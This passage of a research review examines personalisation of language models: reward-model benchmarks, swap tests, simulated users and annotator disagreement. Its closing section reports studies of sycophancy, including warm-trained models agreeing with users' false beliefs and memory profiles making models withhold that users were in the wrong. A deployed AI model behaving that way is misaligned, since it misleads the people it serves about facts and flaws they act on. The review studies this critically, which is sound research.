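The two kinds of answer differ most in personal fit, but the rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on every general quality. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the answers differ only in personal fit. Because of these lower scores, a reward model can pick many of the right answers without any information about the user.

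Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, but it may have had an advantage because it had written all the answers. The models received no information about the user in this test, so the figure shows how accurately a model can judge answers from general quality and common sense. Ma and colleagues nevertheless present it as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation.

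When Gemini received the true rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are easy to judge given the user's preferences. Inferring those preferences from the user's history is harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Their accuracy improved when another model first turned the history into a predicted rubric, and was often higher than with no user information.

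A benchmark for reward models is most useful if a high score predicts better text. Ma and colleagues tested whether this holds, using six reward models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In one test, Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In another, they used PPO to train Qwen to write answers that the reward model scored highly. A larger model then graded the answers against the users' rubrics.

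The benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in the first test and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of later performance, but with only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, InternLM2 1.8B, came second in both tests of generated text. Anyone choosing a reward model to help write for Ben therefore has good reason to test text generated with it as well as its accuracy.

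### What an average hides

Suppose 80 users want positive text and 20 want negative text. One model always writes positive text, while another tailors its text to each user, but imperfectly. Each user compares both models' texts with those of a common baseline.

| Model | 80 users who want positive text | 20 users who want negative text | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 95% | 10% | 78% |
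| Personalised | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average win rates are almost equal, at 78% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10) for the other model and 80% for the personalised model. But compared with the other model, the personalised model's win rate is eight times as high for the minority (80% against 10%) and 15 points lower for the majority (80% against 95%).

A small experiment would not detect the two-point difference between the averages, which exceeds twice its standard error only after about 3,300 comparisons per model. Twenty comparisons per model are plenty to detect the difference between the minority's figures.

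The ranking also depends on the mix of users in the test. If only ten of the 100 users wanted negative text, the always-positive model would average 86.5% and appear clearly better. It has the higher average whenever fewer than about 18% of users want negative text. Researchers should therefore report the win rate for each group, and compare models on the worst-served group as well as on the average.

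Hong and colleagues' results show the same problem. Their trained judge chose answers written with a user's profile over answers written without one in only 45% of comparisons. The figure was 63% for users who often gave feedback and 38% for those who rarely did, and weighting the groups equally raised the overall figure to about 50%. By the judge's assessment, the profiles improved answers for the first group and worsened them for the second, but the 45% alone would suggest that they made answers worse in general.

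#### Results for each user

Group results can also hide differences between users, so it helps to publish each user's result and the number of comparisons behind it. When each user has only a few comparisons, some will seem badly served by chance, as may have happened with the worst-predicted PRISM participants in the MRM experiment.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found that noise can make personalisation appear to matter mainly to a few users. In LaMP's news task, where a model assigns articles to categories, the researchers measured how much accuracy fell for each of 323 users when the model received somebody else's history. A tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total change. But each user had only about five test articles, and the change was almost as concentrated when the researchers shuffled the results among users.

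It is therefore safer to define the groups before looking at the results, for example by the sentiment that users asked for.

### The swap test

A model that ignores the user could still score 80% with both groups if it writes much better than the baseline. To distinguish it from a model that personalises, an experimenter can score the text a model wrote for Anna by Ben's preference, and the text it wrote for Ben by Anna's. The table is based on the assumption that whenever the personalised model's text wins with one group, it would lose with the other.

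| Model | Own text, positive group | Own text, negative group | Swapped text, positive group | Swapped text, negative group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 95% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Personalised | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Better written, same for everyone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Only the personalised model's results change. The 60-point drop measures how much of its success depends on giving each text to the right reader.

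The swap has to be between people with different preferences. If the experimenter paired the 100 users at random, 68% of the swaps would be between people who want the same sentiment, and the personalised model's average would fall only to about 61%. Both people must also have made the same request. If Anna's text is about a comedy and Ben asked about a war film, he may reject it for its topic alone.

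#### Published swap tests

Most published tests give the model another user's history and check whether its output fits the original user less well. Romanova and colleagues compare their own test with five others from 2024 to 2026, all of which change the model's input or its personal weights. For example, *Less Is Personal* swaps whole profiles between users and also replaces single records with records from other users that match in content.

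Matching the content makes a large difference. Romanova and colleagues trained small additions to Qwen2.5-3B that compress six of a user's past articles into a short summary for the model. They then changed the history without retraining. The last row gives results for a separate model trained without any history.

| History | Accuracy on news categories |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched in category and content | 78.4% |
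| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| Removed at test time | 74.5% |
| None, and none in training | 77.1% |

A model given the user's own history was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained to work without a history. Swapping in a random user's history lowered accuracy by ten points, but this overstates the effect of personalisation because much of the drop came from the change of topic. When the model saw only the categories of the past articles, without their text, swapping users produced 86% of the drop.

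For users who weren't in the training data, the model scored 0.65 points higher with a person's own history than with a similar user's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. On four other LaMP tasks, including product ratings and headlines, even substituting a random user's history made almost no difference. A good LaMP score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the individual.

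Researchers can avoid confusing sentiment with topic by reversing only the labels in a user's examples, as Wang and colleagues did in their test of reward models. They should also train a comparison model without user information, because removing the examples only at test time overstates the benefit of personalisation. Doing so raised the apparent gain from 2.3 points to 4.8 in Romanova and colleagues' test.

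Hong and colleagues come closest to swapping the preference instead of the input, by keeping the answers fixed and changing the profile shown to the judge. The judge preferred the personalised answers 37.5% of the time without a profile, 45.2% with the user's true profile, and about 41% with a scrambled one. So a little over half of the increase came from using the correct profile, and the rest came from giving the judge any profile at all.

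## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users. An experimenter knows a simulated user's exact preferences and can collect 100,000 choices from it, which makes checks such as the swap test easy. A real user like Ben is harder to study because he might pick a glowing review by mistake or because of an unusually good mood, and he will get bored long before he has compared a thousand pairs.

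### Three ways to simulate a user

| Simulated user | How it chooses | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A classifier or formula scores both texts | The positive and short-text groups in the max-min film test | Everything except the quality it measures |
| Persona | A language model reads a description and picks | FSPO's Reviews users | Tastes that the description doesn't mention |
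| Mixture of reward models | A weighted sum of several reward models' scores | PersonalLLM | Tastes that none of the reward models has |

A fixed rule is easy to check but crude, since a sentiment classifier never finds a rave excessive.

Personas are richer, but a language model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out, and what it fills in varies. Singh and colleagues measured this for their Roleplay users by having GPT-4o make the same choice ten times. Entropy for two options ranges from 0 (always the same choice) to 0.69 (a coin toss). The average was 0.64 before they added details to the descriptions, which corresponds to picking the same response about 66% of the time, and 0.13 afterwards, which corresponds to about 97%. The finished personas are probably more consistent than real people.

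#### Mixtures of reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, create users without describing them. They took ten public reward models, which disagree about which good answer is best, and gave each simulated user $i$ a different weight for each one:

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{i,b}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a whole into random shares. Its parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. With a very small α, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population consists of ten types. With a large α, every user's weight is spread almost evenly across the reward models, so all users want the same answers.

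The sum of a user's squared weights measures how heavily that user relies on a few of the ten reward models. It is 1 for a user who copies one model and 0.1 for a user who weights all ten equally. Its average is 0.92 at α = 0.01, 0.70 at α = 0.05 and 0.55 at α = 0.1, the three values that Zollo and colleagues tested. Even at α = 0.1, most of the 1,000 users rely heavily on one or two reward models, so they are much less varied than their number suggests.

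The simulated users, each a mixture of reward models, chose among eight answers to each of 1,000 questions. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote the answers. For comparison, Zollo and colleagues had a single reward model choose on behalf of 500 written personas. The most popular answer won a majority of the personas' votes on about 90% of questions, but a majority of the mixtures' votes on only about half. At least five of the eight answers were the favourite of at least one user on roughly 60% of questions with mixtures and 30% with personas.

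The personas may have agreed so often because a reward model isn't built to play a role. A chatbot told to act as each person might have produced more variety. More disagreement isn't necessarily more realistic, so the researchers also gave the mixtures survey questions and compared the spread of answers with that of the American public. The match scored 0.839 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than any language model in the original survey study.

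That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's ada, an old and very small model, scored between 0.78 and 0.84 across demographic groups, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored only 0.66 to 0.72. A model can apparently score well by spreading its answers widely. A simulated population can also match the public overall even if none of its members resembles a real person.

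#### What divides the simulated users?

To find out what the users preferred, Zollo and colleagues took 1,000 users at α = 0.05 and collected each user's most and least preferred answers to every test question. For each user, they then fitted a small model to distinguish the two using features of the text. One set of features covered formality, educational value and five emotional qualities: approval, caring, excitement, joy and optimism. Another covered wording and layout, including length, punctuation and lists.

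Most users favoured educational answers and disliked very formal ones, though to different degrees. They had no common preference for length or bullet points. They also disagreed more on questions containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where". The emotional features are the closest to tone, but Zollo and colleagues don't identify any of them as dividing users into groups with opposite preferences.

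The method is unlikely to produce a simulated user like Ben. The weights can't be negative, so if all ten reward models score a kind answer above a cruel one, every mixture of them does too. To simulate users with opposed tastes in sentiment, an experimenter would have to add a reward model that scores negative text higher.

A further test shows that a model's answers can score higher with these users without being tailored to their preferences. Zollo and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer new questions with a few past answers in its prompt. Its scores rose even when these examples were the user's least favourite answers labelled as favourites, presumably because stronger models had written all of them.

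### Moods and occasions

All three kinds of simulated user have one fixed preference, whereas a person's choices vary. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people answer less consistently when they care little about the subject or when the options are nearly alike. An experimenter can imitate this inconsistency with random errors, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

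Moods are harder to imitate because they affect many choices at once. Suppose Anna wants glowing reviews on 70% of evenings and harsh ones on the other 30%, and her preference never changes within an evening. If an experimenter infers her preference from a few of Monday's choices and tests it on the rest, it will be 100% accurate. On another evening, the preference inferred on Monday would be right only 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²), while always giving her glowing reviews would be right 70% of the time.

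This also weakens the earlier calculation in which two matching choices made a newcomer 81 times as likely to be like Anna as like Ben. The calculation assumes the errors in the two choices are independent. If both choices come from the same mood, the second adds little evidence, and the odds stay closer to 9 to 1.

A user's preferences also depend on the occasion. For example, Anna may want a rave review when she is reading for pleasure but a frank one before she buys a ticket. No amount of data on her average taste would reveal this unless the system also recorded why she was asking.

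### FSPO's study with 50 people

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on real people as well as personas. They recruited 50 participants, evenly split by gender and continent, through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each participant chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and these choices became the examples in FSPO's prompt. The participant then compared FSPO's response with another model's on 11 new questions. The researchers asked participants to choose based on their own preferences and on which response was most helpful.

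To limit the effect of superficial differences, the researchers had the untrained model write about as many words as FSPO (around 250), in paragraphs instead of lists, and made sure that both responses offered the same number of suggestions. Participants preferred FSPO in 68.2% of comparisons with the untrained model and in 72.3% of comparisons with a model that had supervised training on varied responses. With simulated users, FSPO had beaten the untrained model 82.6% of the time.

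#### Could the result be chance?

The paper reports a one-sided binomial test with a *p*-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹. This test treats the comparisons as independent. But a participant who likes FSPO's style will probably choose it repeatedly, so 11 answers from one person carry less information than single answers from 11 people. Singh and colleagues don't mention adjusting for this.

A common correction divides the number of comparisons by 1 + (11 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If all 50 participants made the comparison with the untrained model, there were 550 answers. With ρ = 0.1, these count as 275 answers. At the extreme of ρ = 1, where each person always gives the same answer, they count as 50, of which 34 favour FSPO. The *p*-value is then about 0.008, so the result would still be significant.

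The number of comparisons is uncertain, though. A rate of 68.2% in 550 independent comparisons would give a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁷, but the published *p*-value fits about 250 comparisons, or 23 people. With 23 people, the *p*-value would be about 0.05 in the extreme case and still far below 0.001 with ρ = 0.1, so the result is still unlikely to be due to chance.

#### Did personalisation cause it?

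It is much less clear that participants preferred FSPO because it had adapted to them. Unlike the other two models, FSPO had received preference training on the Roleplay pairs, and this training can improve answers for everyone. In the simulated test, a shared model with that training beat the untrained model 72.4% of the time, a higher win rate than FSPO had with real people. A swap test, with responses based on someone else's choices, would have shown how much the personal information contributed.

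The study used general questions asking for recommendations, so it didn't compare glowing reviews with scathing ones, where personalisation probably matters more. Participants also gave the examples and judged the results in one session, so the study couldn't show whether learned preferences last. Singh and colleagues call the study preliminary.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues asked whether the choice of dataset explains why some personalisation methods look so successful. They tested eight methods on three datasets, building the reward models from Llama 2 7B.

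- P-SOUPS is the simulated data from *Personalized Soups*, with six users who each hold one side of three opposed preferences.
- TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, which real annotators compared. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had labelled the most.
- The PersonalLLM data treat eight of that project's reward models as eight users.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
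|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 real | 8 simulated |
| Pairs on which anyone disagrees | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often each user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency of each user | perfect | unknown | perfect |

The simplest personalised method, which trains a separate reward model on each person's choices, did well throughout and came second overall. P-RLHF's approach of learning user embeddings did best and was up to 6% more accurate. Putting a user's three most relevant past choices into the prompt of an ordinary language model did worst, with results close to guessing.

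Methods differed by up to 36% where users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, the shared model and every other method except prompting performed about equally well. On P-SOUPS, some methods did not improve with more training data. A model that received the user's ID in its prompt never learned the opposed preferences.

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by the "room for personalization", the gap between how accurately a shared model can predict a person's choices and how consistent that person is. They suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, based on a measure of reliability used in surveys. If that means people repeat about 90% of their choices, a model that always predicts the majority's choice comes within three to nine percentage points of the limit for each TL;DR annotator. P-SOUPS users are perfectly consistent but agree with the majority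 little more than half the time, which leaves over 40 points to gain.

#### The user who disagrees

One of the PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model failed to predict this user's choices, while a separate reward model succeeded. P-RLHF's approach, which had the highest average accuracy, only partly succeeded. The method with the highest average accuracy may therefore not be the best for Ben, because what it learns from other users pulls its predictions towards their taste.

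However, a separate reward model for each user needs a lot of data, and the ones in this experiment were trained on as many as 100,000 pairs. Dong and colleagues therefore also tested methods for new users who supplied only 30, 100 or 300 pairs. Group preference optimisation, in which a small network is trained on one user after another to predict their preferences from a few examples, came close to the accuracy of models trained on a user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the shared model.

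The test of new users covered only the PersonalLLM data, and the same network had failed to learn the opposed preferences in P-SOUPS. New users in PersonalLLM can be mixtures of reward models the network has already seen, in which case it only has to work out the proportions. A person whose taste is new to the system would be a harder test.

#### The cost to safety and reasoning

Training a model to suit one person's preferences can make it worse at other things. Dong and colleagues tested for this by taking a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning and training it further on individual users' choices. They then ran it on RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

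Training on the TL;DR annotators barely changed the results. Training on the P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM users made the model better at predicting their choices but up to 20% worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this the "personalization tax".

Some of this tax may come from further training on a narrow set of examples, which can make a model lose other skills, rather than from personalisation. The paper doesn't report results for the same model trained on everyone's pooled choices. The stable TL;DR results are some evidence against this explanation, since summaries are a narrow subject too. But the TL;DR annotators mostly agreed with one another, so a personalised model had little to learn.

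The experiment also tested only reward models. A language model trained on the damaged scores might write less safe or less logical answers, or the KL penalty might keep it close enough to the reference model to prevent that. The experiment therefore showed the tax only in reward models' scores, and only with simulated users whose disagreements the experimenters had built in.

### How much do real people disagree?

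On 49% of TL;DR pairs, at least one of the five annotators disagreed with the others. People with similar tastes could also disagree this often, so the figure doesn't by itself show that the annotators' tastes varied.

Suppose all five find half of the pairs easy and always agree on them, and toss a coin on the other half because the two summaries seem equally good. If everyone judges every pair, the results would be:

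| | Identical tastes, half the pairs a coin toss | TL;DR annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone disagrees | 47% | 49% |
| At least two of the five dissent | 31% | 27% |
| Average agreement with the majority | 84% | 81–87% |

The imaginary annotators match the real ones closely, even though they have no individual differences in taste. These figures therefore can't show whether the real annotators disagreed because their tastes differed or because the options were hard to choose between. Showing people the same pairs again would help to tell. The imaginary annotators would agree with their own earlier choices 75% of the time, exactly as often as with each other's. Real differences in taste would make people agree with themselves more often than with others.

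#### A 2026 study of annotators

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) looked for groups among 21 TL;DR annotators. They trained GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model from 2021, to predict the annotators' choices while learning an embedding for each person. They then used the embeddings to split the annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each group.

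The shared model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are barely better than guessing, and the paper doesn't test whether the differences could be due to chance. It also doesn't report the shared model's accuracy on each group, so the shared and group models can't be compared on the same choices. The low accuracy seems to be a weakness of the model, because Cai and colleagues' shared reward model correctly predicted 68% of choices between forum summaries.

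The embeddings themselves are weak evidence that the annotators form groups. With eight numbers per person, the study found pairs of annotators with similarities as high as 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 people form 210 pairs, and about one pair would be expected to exceed 0.80 if the embeddings were random. With 16 numbers per person, the highest similarity Shashidhar and colleagues mention was 0.45 for the 21 people and 0.68 for a larger set of 40, again no higher than random embeddings would produce. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

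#### PRISM

PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) covers far more people. Participants from many countries rated answers in their own conversations with chatbots, which is more natural than a labelling task. But because they asked different questions, they rarely judged the same answers, so a difference between two participants' ratings can reflect their questions as much as their tastes.

Singh and colleagues object that many of PRISM's questions concern values and controversies, such as who is right in a war, which people don't usually ask an assistant about. Dong and colleagues left PRISM out of their comparison because it has too little data on each person. The half-point gain that Cai and colleagues found on PRISM may therefore reflect this shortage of data more than how similar people are. The chatbots also date from 2023, and participants comparing today's more polished answers might disagree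 about different things.

#### Communities instead of individuals

If there is too little data on each person, a developer could personalise for groups. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used comments from 187 Reddit communities covering science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They counted one comment as preferred to another if it received at least twice as many upvotes despite being posted later. They trained Llama 2 7B on these pairs with DPO, putting the community's name before each question.

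The table compares this method with the same training without names. The first two columns show how often a separate reward model predicted the preferred comment. For the last two, GPT-4 judged which of two generated answers would get more upvotes in the community.

| Topic | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name | Wins over DPO without names | Wins when given a random community's name instead of the right one |
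|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Knowing the community improved prediction accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and personal information similarly added little on PRISM. The generated answers improved more clearly. Every figure for the swap test in the last column is below 50%, which shows that the model had learned something specific about each community. The effect was largest in politics, where communities differ most obviously in their values.

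Kumar and colleagues also found that the community's name helped less when a classifier could identify the community from the question. A system can therefore infer a good deal about a user's preferences from the request, without any history.

Human judges gave a similar overall result. Across eight communities, they favoured the answers written with the community's name in 46.5% of 717 judgements and the other answers in 37.1%, with the rest tied. In the history communities, where the improvement had been largest according to GPT-4, the human judgements were mixed. Few judges were regular members of the relevant community, and they guessed which answer would get more upvotes instead of saying which they preferred. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy for the community's own opinion.

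A model fitted to a community is still shared by its members, so it would work poorly for Ben if most people on his film forum liked glowing reviews. Community preferences are more useful as a first guess about a newcomer's preferences, which the newcomer's own choices can then correct.

#### Evidence on tone

TL;DR, PRISM and the Reddit communities mix tone with accuracy, relevance and opinion, so none of them shows how much people differ in the tone they like. Readers in Diallo and colleagues' study judged emotional tone separately, and individual readers often disagreed about how strongly a text expressed it. But they rated the tone they perceived, not whether they liked it, and two people can agree that an answer is warm when only one of them likes it.

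A better test would have people choose between warm and dry versions of the same answers, then have them choose again some weeks later and for a different purpose, such as getting advice instead of chatting. How often they made the same choice would show how much of a preference lasts, and therefore how much a personalised model could learn.

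## Does giving users the tone they prefer change what they are told?

Even if Anna's preference for a warm tone lasts, an assistant that acts on it may also change what it tells her. Suppose she asks it to assess her plan to deliver lunch boxes to offices. She would charge £8 a box, but by her own figures the ingredients cost £6 and delivery costs £3, so she would lose £1 on every sale. Here are four possible answers.

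| | States the flaw | Hides the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | "What a lovely menu, and you know your customers. Before you spend anything, though, fix the price: each box costs you £9 and sells for £8. Could you charge £10?" | "What a lovely menu, and you know your customers. You could be selling 500 boxes a week by summer. Go for it!" |
| Blunt | "Each box costs £9 and sells for £8. Don't launch at that price." | "The menu is fine and there is demand. Launch." |

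The rows differ in tone and the columns in verdict, the judgement that Anna would act on. Both encouraging answers suit her taste, but if she follows the one that hides the flaw and sells 500 boxes a week, she will lose £500 a week. Every sentence in that answer could be true, so a check for false statements wouldn't catch the problem. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

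A one-sided text isn't always sycophantic. If Anna asks for a glowing film review to read for fun, or for a sales pitch for her lunch boxes, positive sentiment is part of the request, and she knows the text leaves out the weaknesses. If she asks for an assessment of a plan, she will take a positive answer to mean the plan is sound.

A system that infers a user's taste can blur this difference. Suppose Anna asks whether a film is good before buying a ticket, and the system gives her a rave review because she has always preferred them. She can't tell that it would have given Ben the opposite verdict.

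### How a taste for warmth can teach a model to hide flaws

Suppose a reward model scores answers with two weights, $a$ for an encouraging tone and $b$ for stating a flaw. Anna repeatedly chooses between an encouraging answer that hides the flaw and a blunt one that states it, and she picks the encouraging one 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap $a - b$ is then about 2.2, but several pairs of weights would produce that gap.

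| $a$ | $b$ | What the weights imply about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.0 | She wants encouragement and wants to hear about flaws |
| 2.2 | 0 | She wants encouragement and doesn't care about flaws |
| 1.1 | −1.1 | She wants encouragement and doesn't want to hear about flaws |

All three rows fit her choices equally well, but many training methods favour small weights, and $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest in the last row. The model would therefore learn to hide flaws from Anna, although her choices don't show that she wants this. Having her choose between the two encouraging answers would measure $b$ directly, but ordinary feedback rarely includes such a comparison.

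### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a language model's tone can be changed without affecting its accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to show empathy, offer reassurance and write like a trusted friend while preserving every factual detail, so the new answers should have differed from the old ones only in tone and style. The prompt appears in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

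The researchers trained five models on the warm answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers. The warm models had higher error rates on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

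Next, they added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, a user who feels down about everything asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
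| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an incorrect belief | 11.0 |
| The question, an incorrect belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, which can only describe the worse conditions, because the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. In the fourth row, the user's incorrect belief accounts for about four of the 11 points, since warm models already made 6.8 points more errors on plain questions in the same analysis.

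#### Four checks on the cause

Training can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran four further tests.

- General ability: The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge.
- Length: Warm answers were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter answers contained more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.
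- Cold training: The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct and unemotional. Results ranged from 3 points more errors than the original model to 13 points fewer.
- Prompting: Asking three of the models to be warm, without training them, sometimes lowered accuracy too, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The cold training is the most important check because it used the same conversations and training procedure but reversed the tone. If training on rewritten conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should also have become worse.

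#### The case against blaming warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked a model trained on the original, unrewritten answers. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of three versions of it. One version kept the original answers, one made every answer warm, and one, called "adaptive", matched the tone to the subject. The table shows each version's scores averaged over the three models.

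| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

Training on the original answers hurt performance on the first three tests as much as training on warm ones did. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

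This is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training didn't make the larger ones less accurate. The two teams also used very different amounts of data, and neither ran the other's control. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any such training, and larger ones mainly when trained to be warm. Training GPT-4o or Llama 70B on the original answers would test this.

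Shi and colleagues also found that training models to be uniformly warm made them less honest, as measured by whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked neutrally. In this second experiment, they trained three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training lowered honesty from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. Adaptive training, which varied the style of the answers to the same requests, gave higher scores than warm training in all three models, at 42%, 51% and 62%. The adaptive answers included firm replies to users who were seeking agreement, so they differed from the warm ones in more than tone.

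A separate test of sycophancy can't show whether warmth training makes models more sycophantic, because models without that training already chose the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase.

Tone instructions in the prompt gave mixed results. With GPT-4o mini, an instruction to be warm throughout lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but an instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts did not lower it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction to be warm throughout raised accuracy in mathematics from 39% to 65%, probably because the long prompt led the model to reason in steps. Neither team tested ChatGPT's warmth setting, which may behave differently.

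### Do profiles, memory and long conversations increase sycophancy?

An assistant with a memory might store the note "Anna responds well to encouragement" and retrieve it when she submits her plan. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls it "memory-induced sycophancy" when a stored belief or preference shapes an answer it shouldn't affect. *PersistBench* (2026) applies the term to questions whose answer should be the same whoever asks. The note is a good reason to praise Anna's menu first, but it shouldn't change the assistant's answer on whether £8 covers £9.

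#### Evidence from real users

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. They gave five models either the students' conversations or a short memory profile distilled from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong, so the test measured the verdict and not the tone.

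| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by changing how they tell a model to use its memory, without deleting any of that memory.

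The students also rated explanations of political topics that the model wrote with and without access to their conversations. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately. The shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Nobody had asked for a partisan explanation, so a student would have had no reason to suspect that they were reading one.

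#### Evidence from newer models

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with simulated users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular persona, and counted only inappropriate agreement, so agreeing with a correct claim did not count against a model. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase came from the relevant personal information rather than the extra text, since somebody else's profile made little difference and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points.

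The rate rose in all 14 models, by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini (2024) but by 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus (early 2026). Together with GPT-5.1's result in the student study, this suggests that developers can largely prevent the effect, but not that the whole industry has done so. Both studies predate the newest models. The low figure for Claude also comes from messages with a single annotated claim, which may be easier to resist than a long conversation.

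How the user asked mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. Anna might therefore make inappropriate agreement less likely by adding "tell me what's wrong with it".

Pressure over several messages makes sycophancy more common. On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic answers in 7.0% of longer exchanges and 2.5% of single-message ones. In *FIGS* (2026), users applied flattery and pressure over five messages. Only 6% of the sycophantic failures occurred in the first reply and 31% in the last, whereas an even spread would put 20% in each. Most of the tests above use a single message, so they may miss much of the problem.

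#### Evidence that points the other way

Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured tone and verdict separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a randomly chosen description of the user. GPT-4o mini judged which answer showed more of each quality. A result of 50% means the description made no difference.

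| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 66% | 64% |
| Hedges or defers | 70% | 68% |
| Accepts the user's view of the problem | 27% | 51% |

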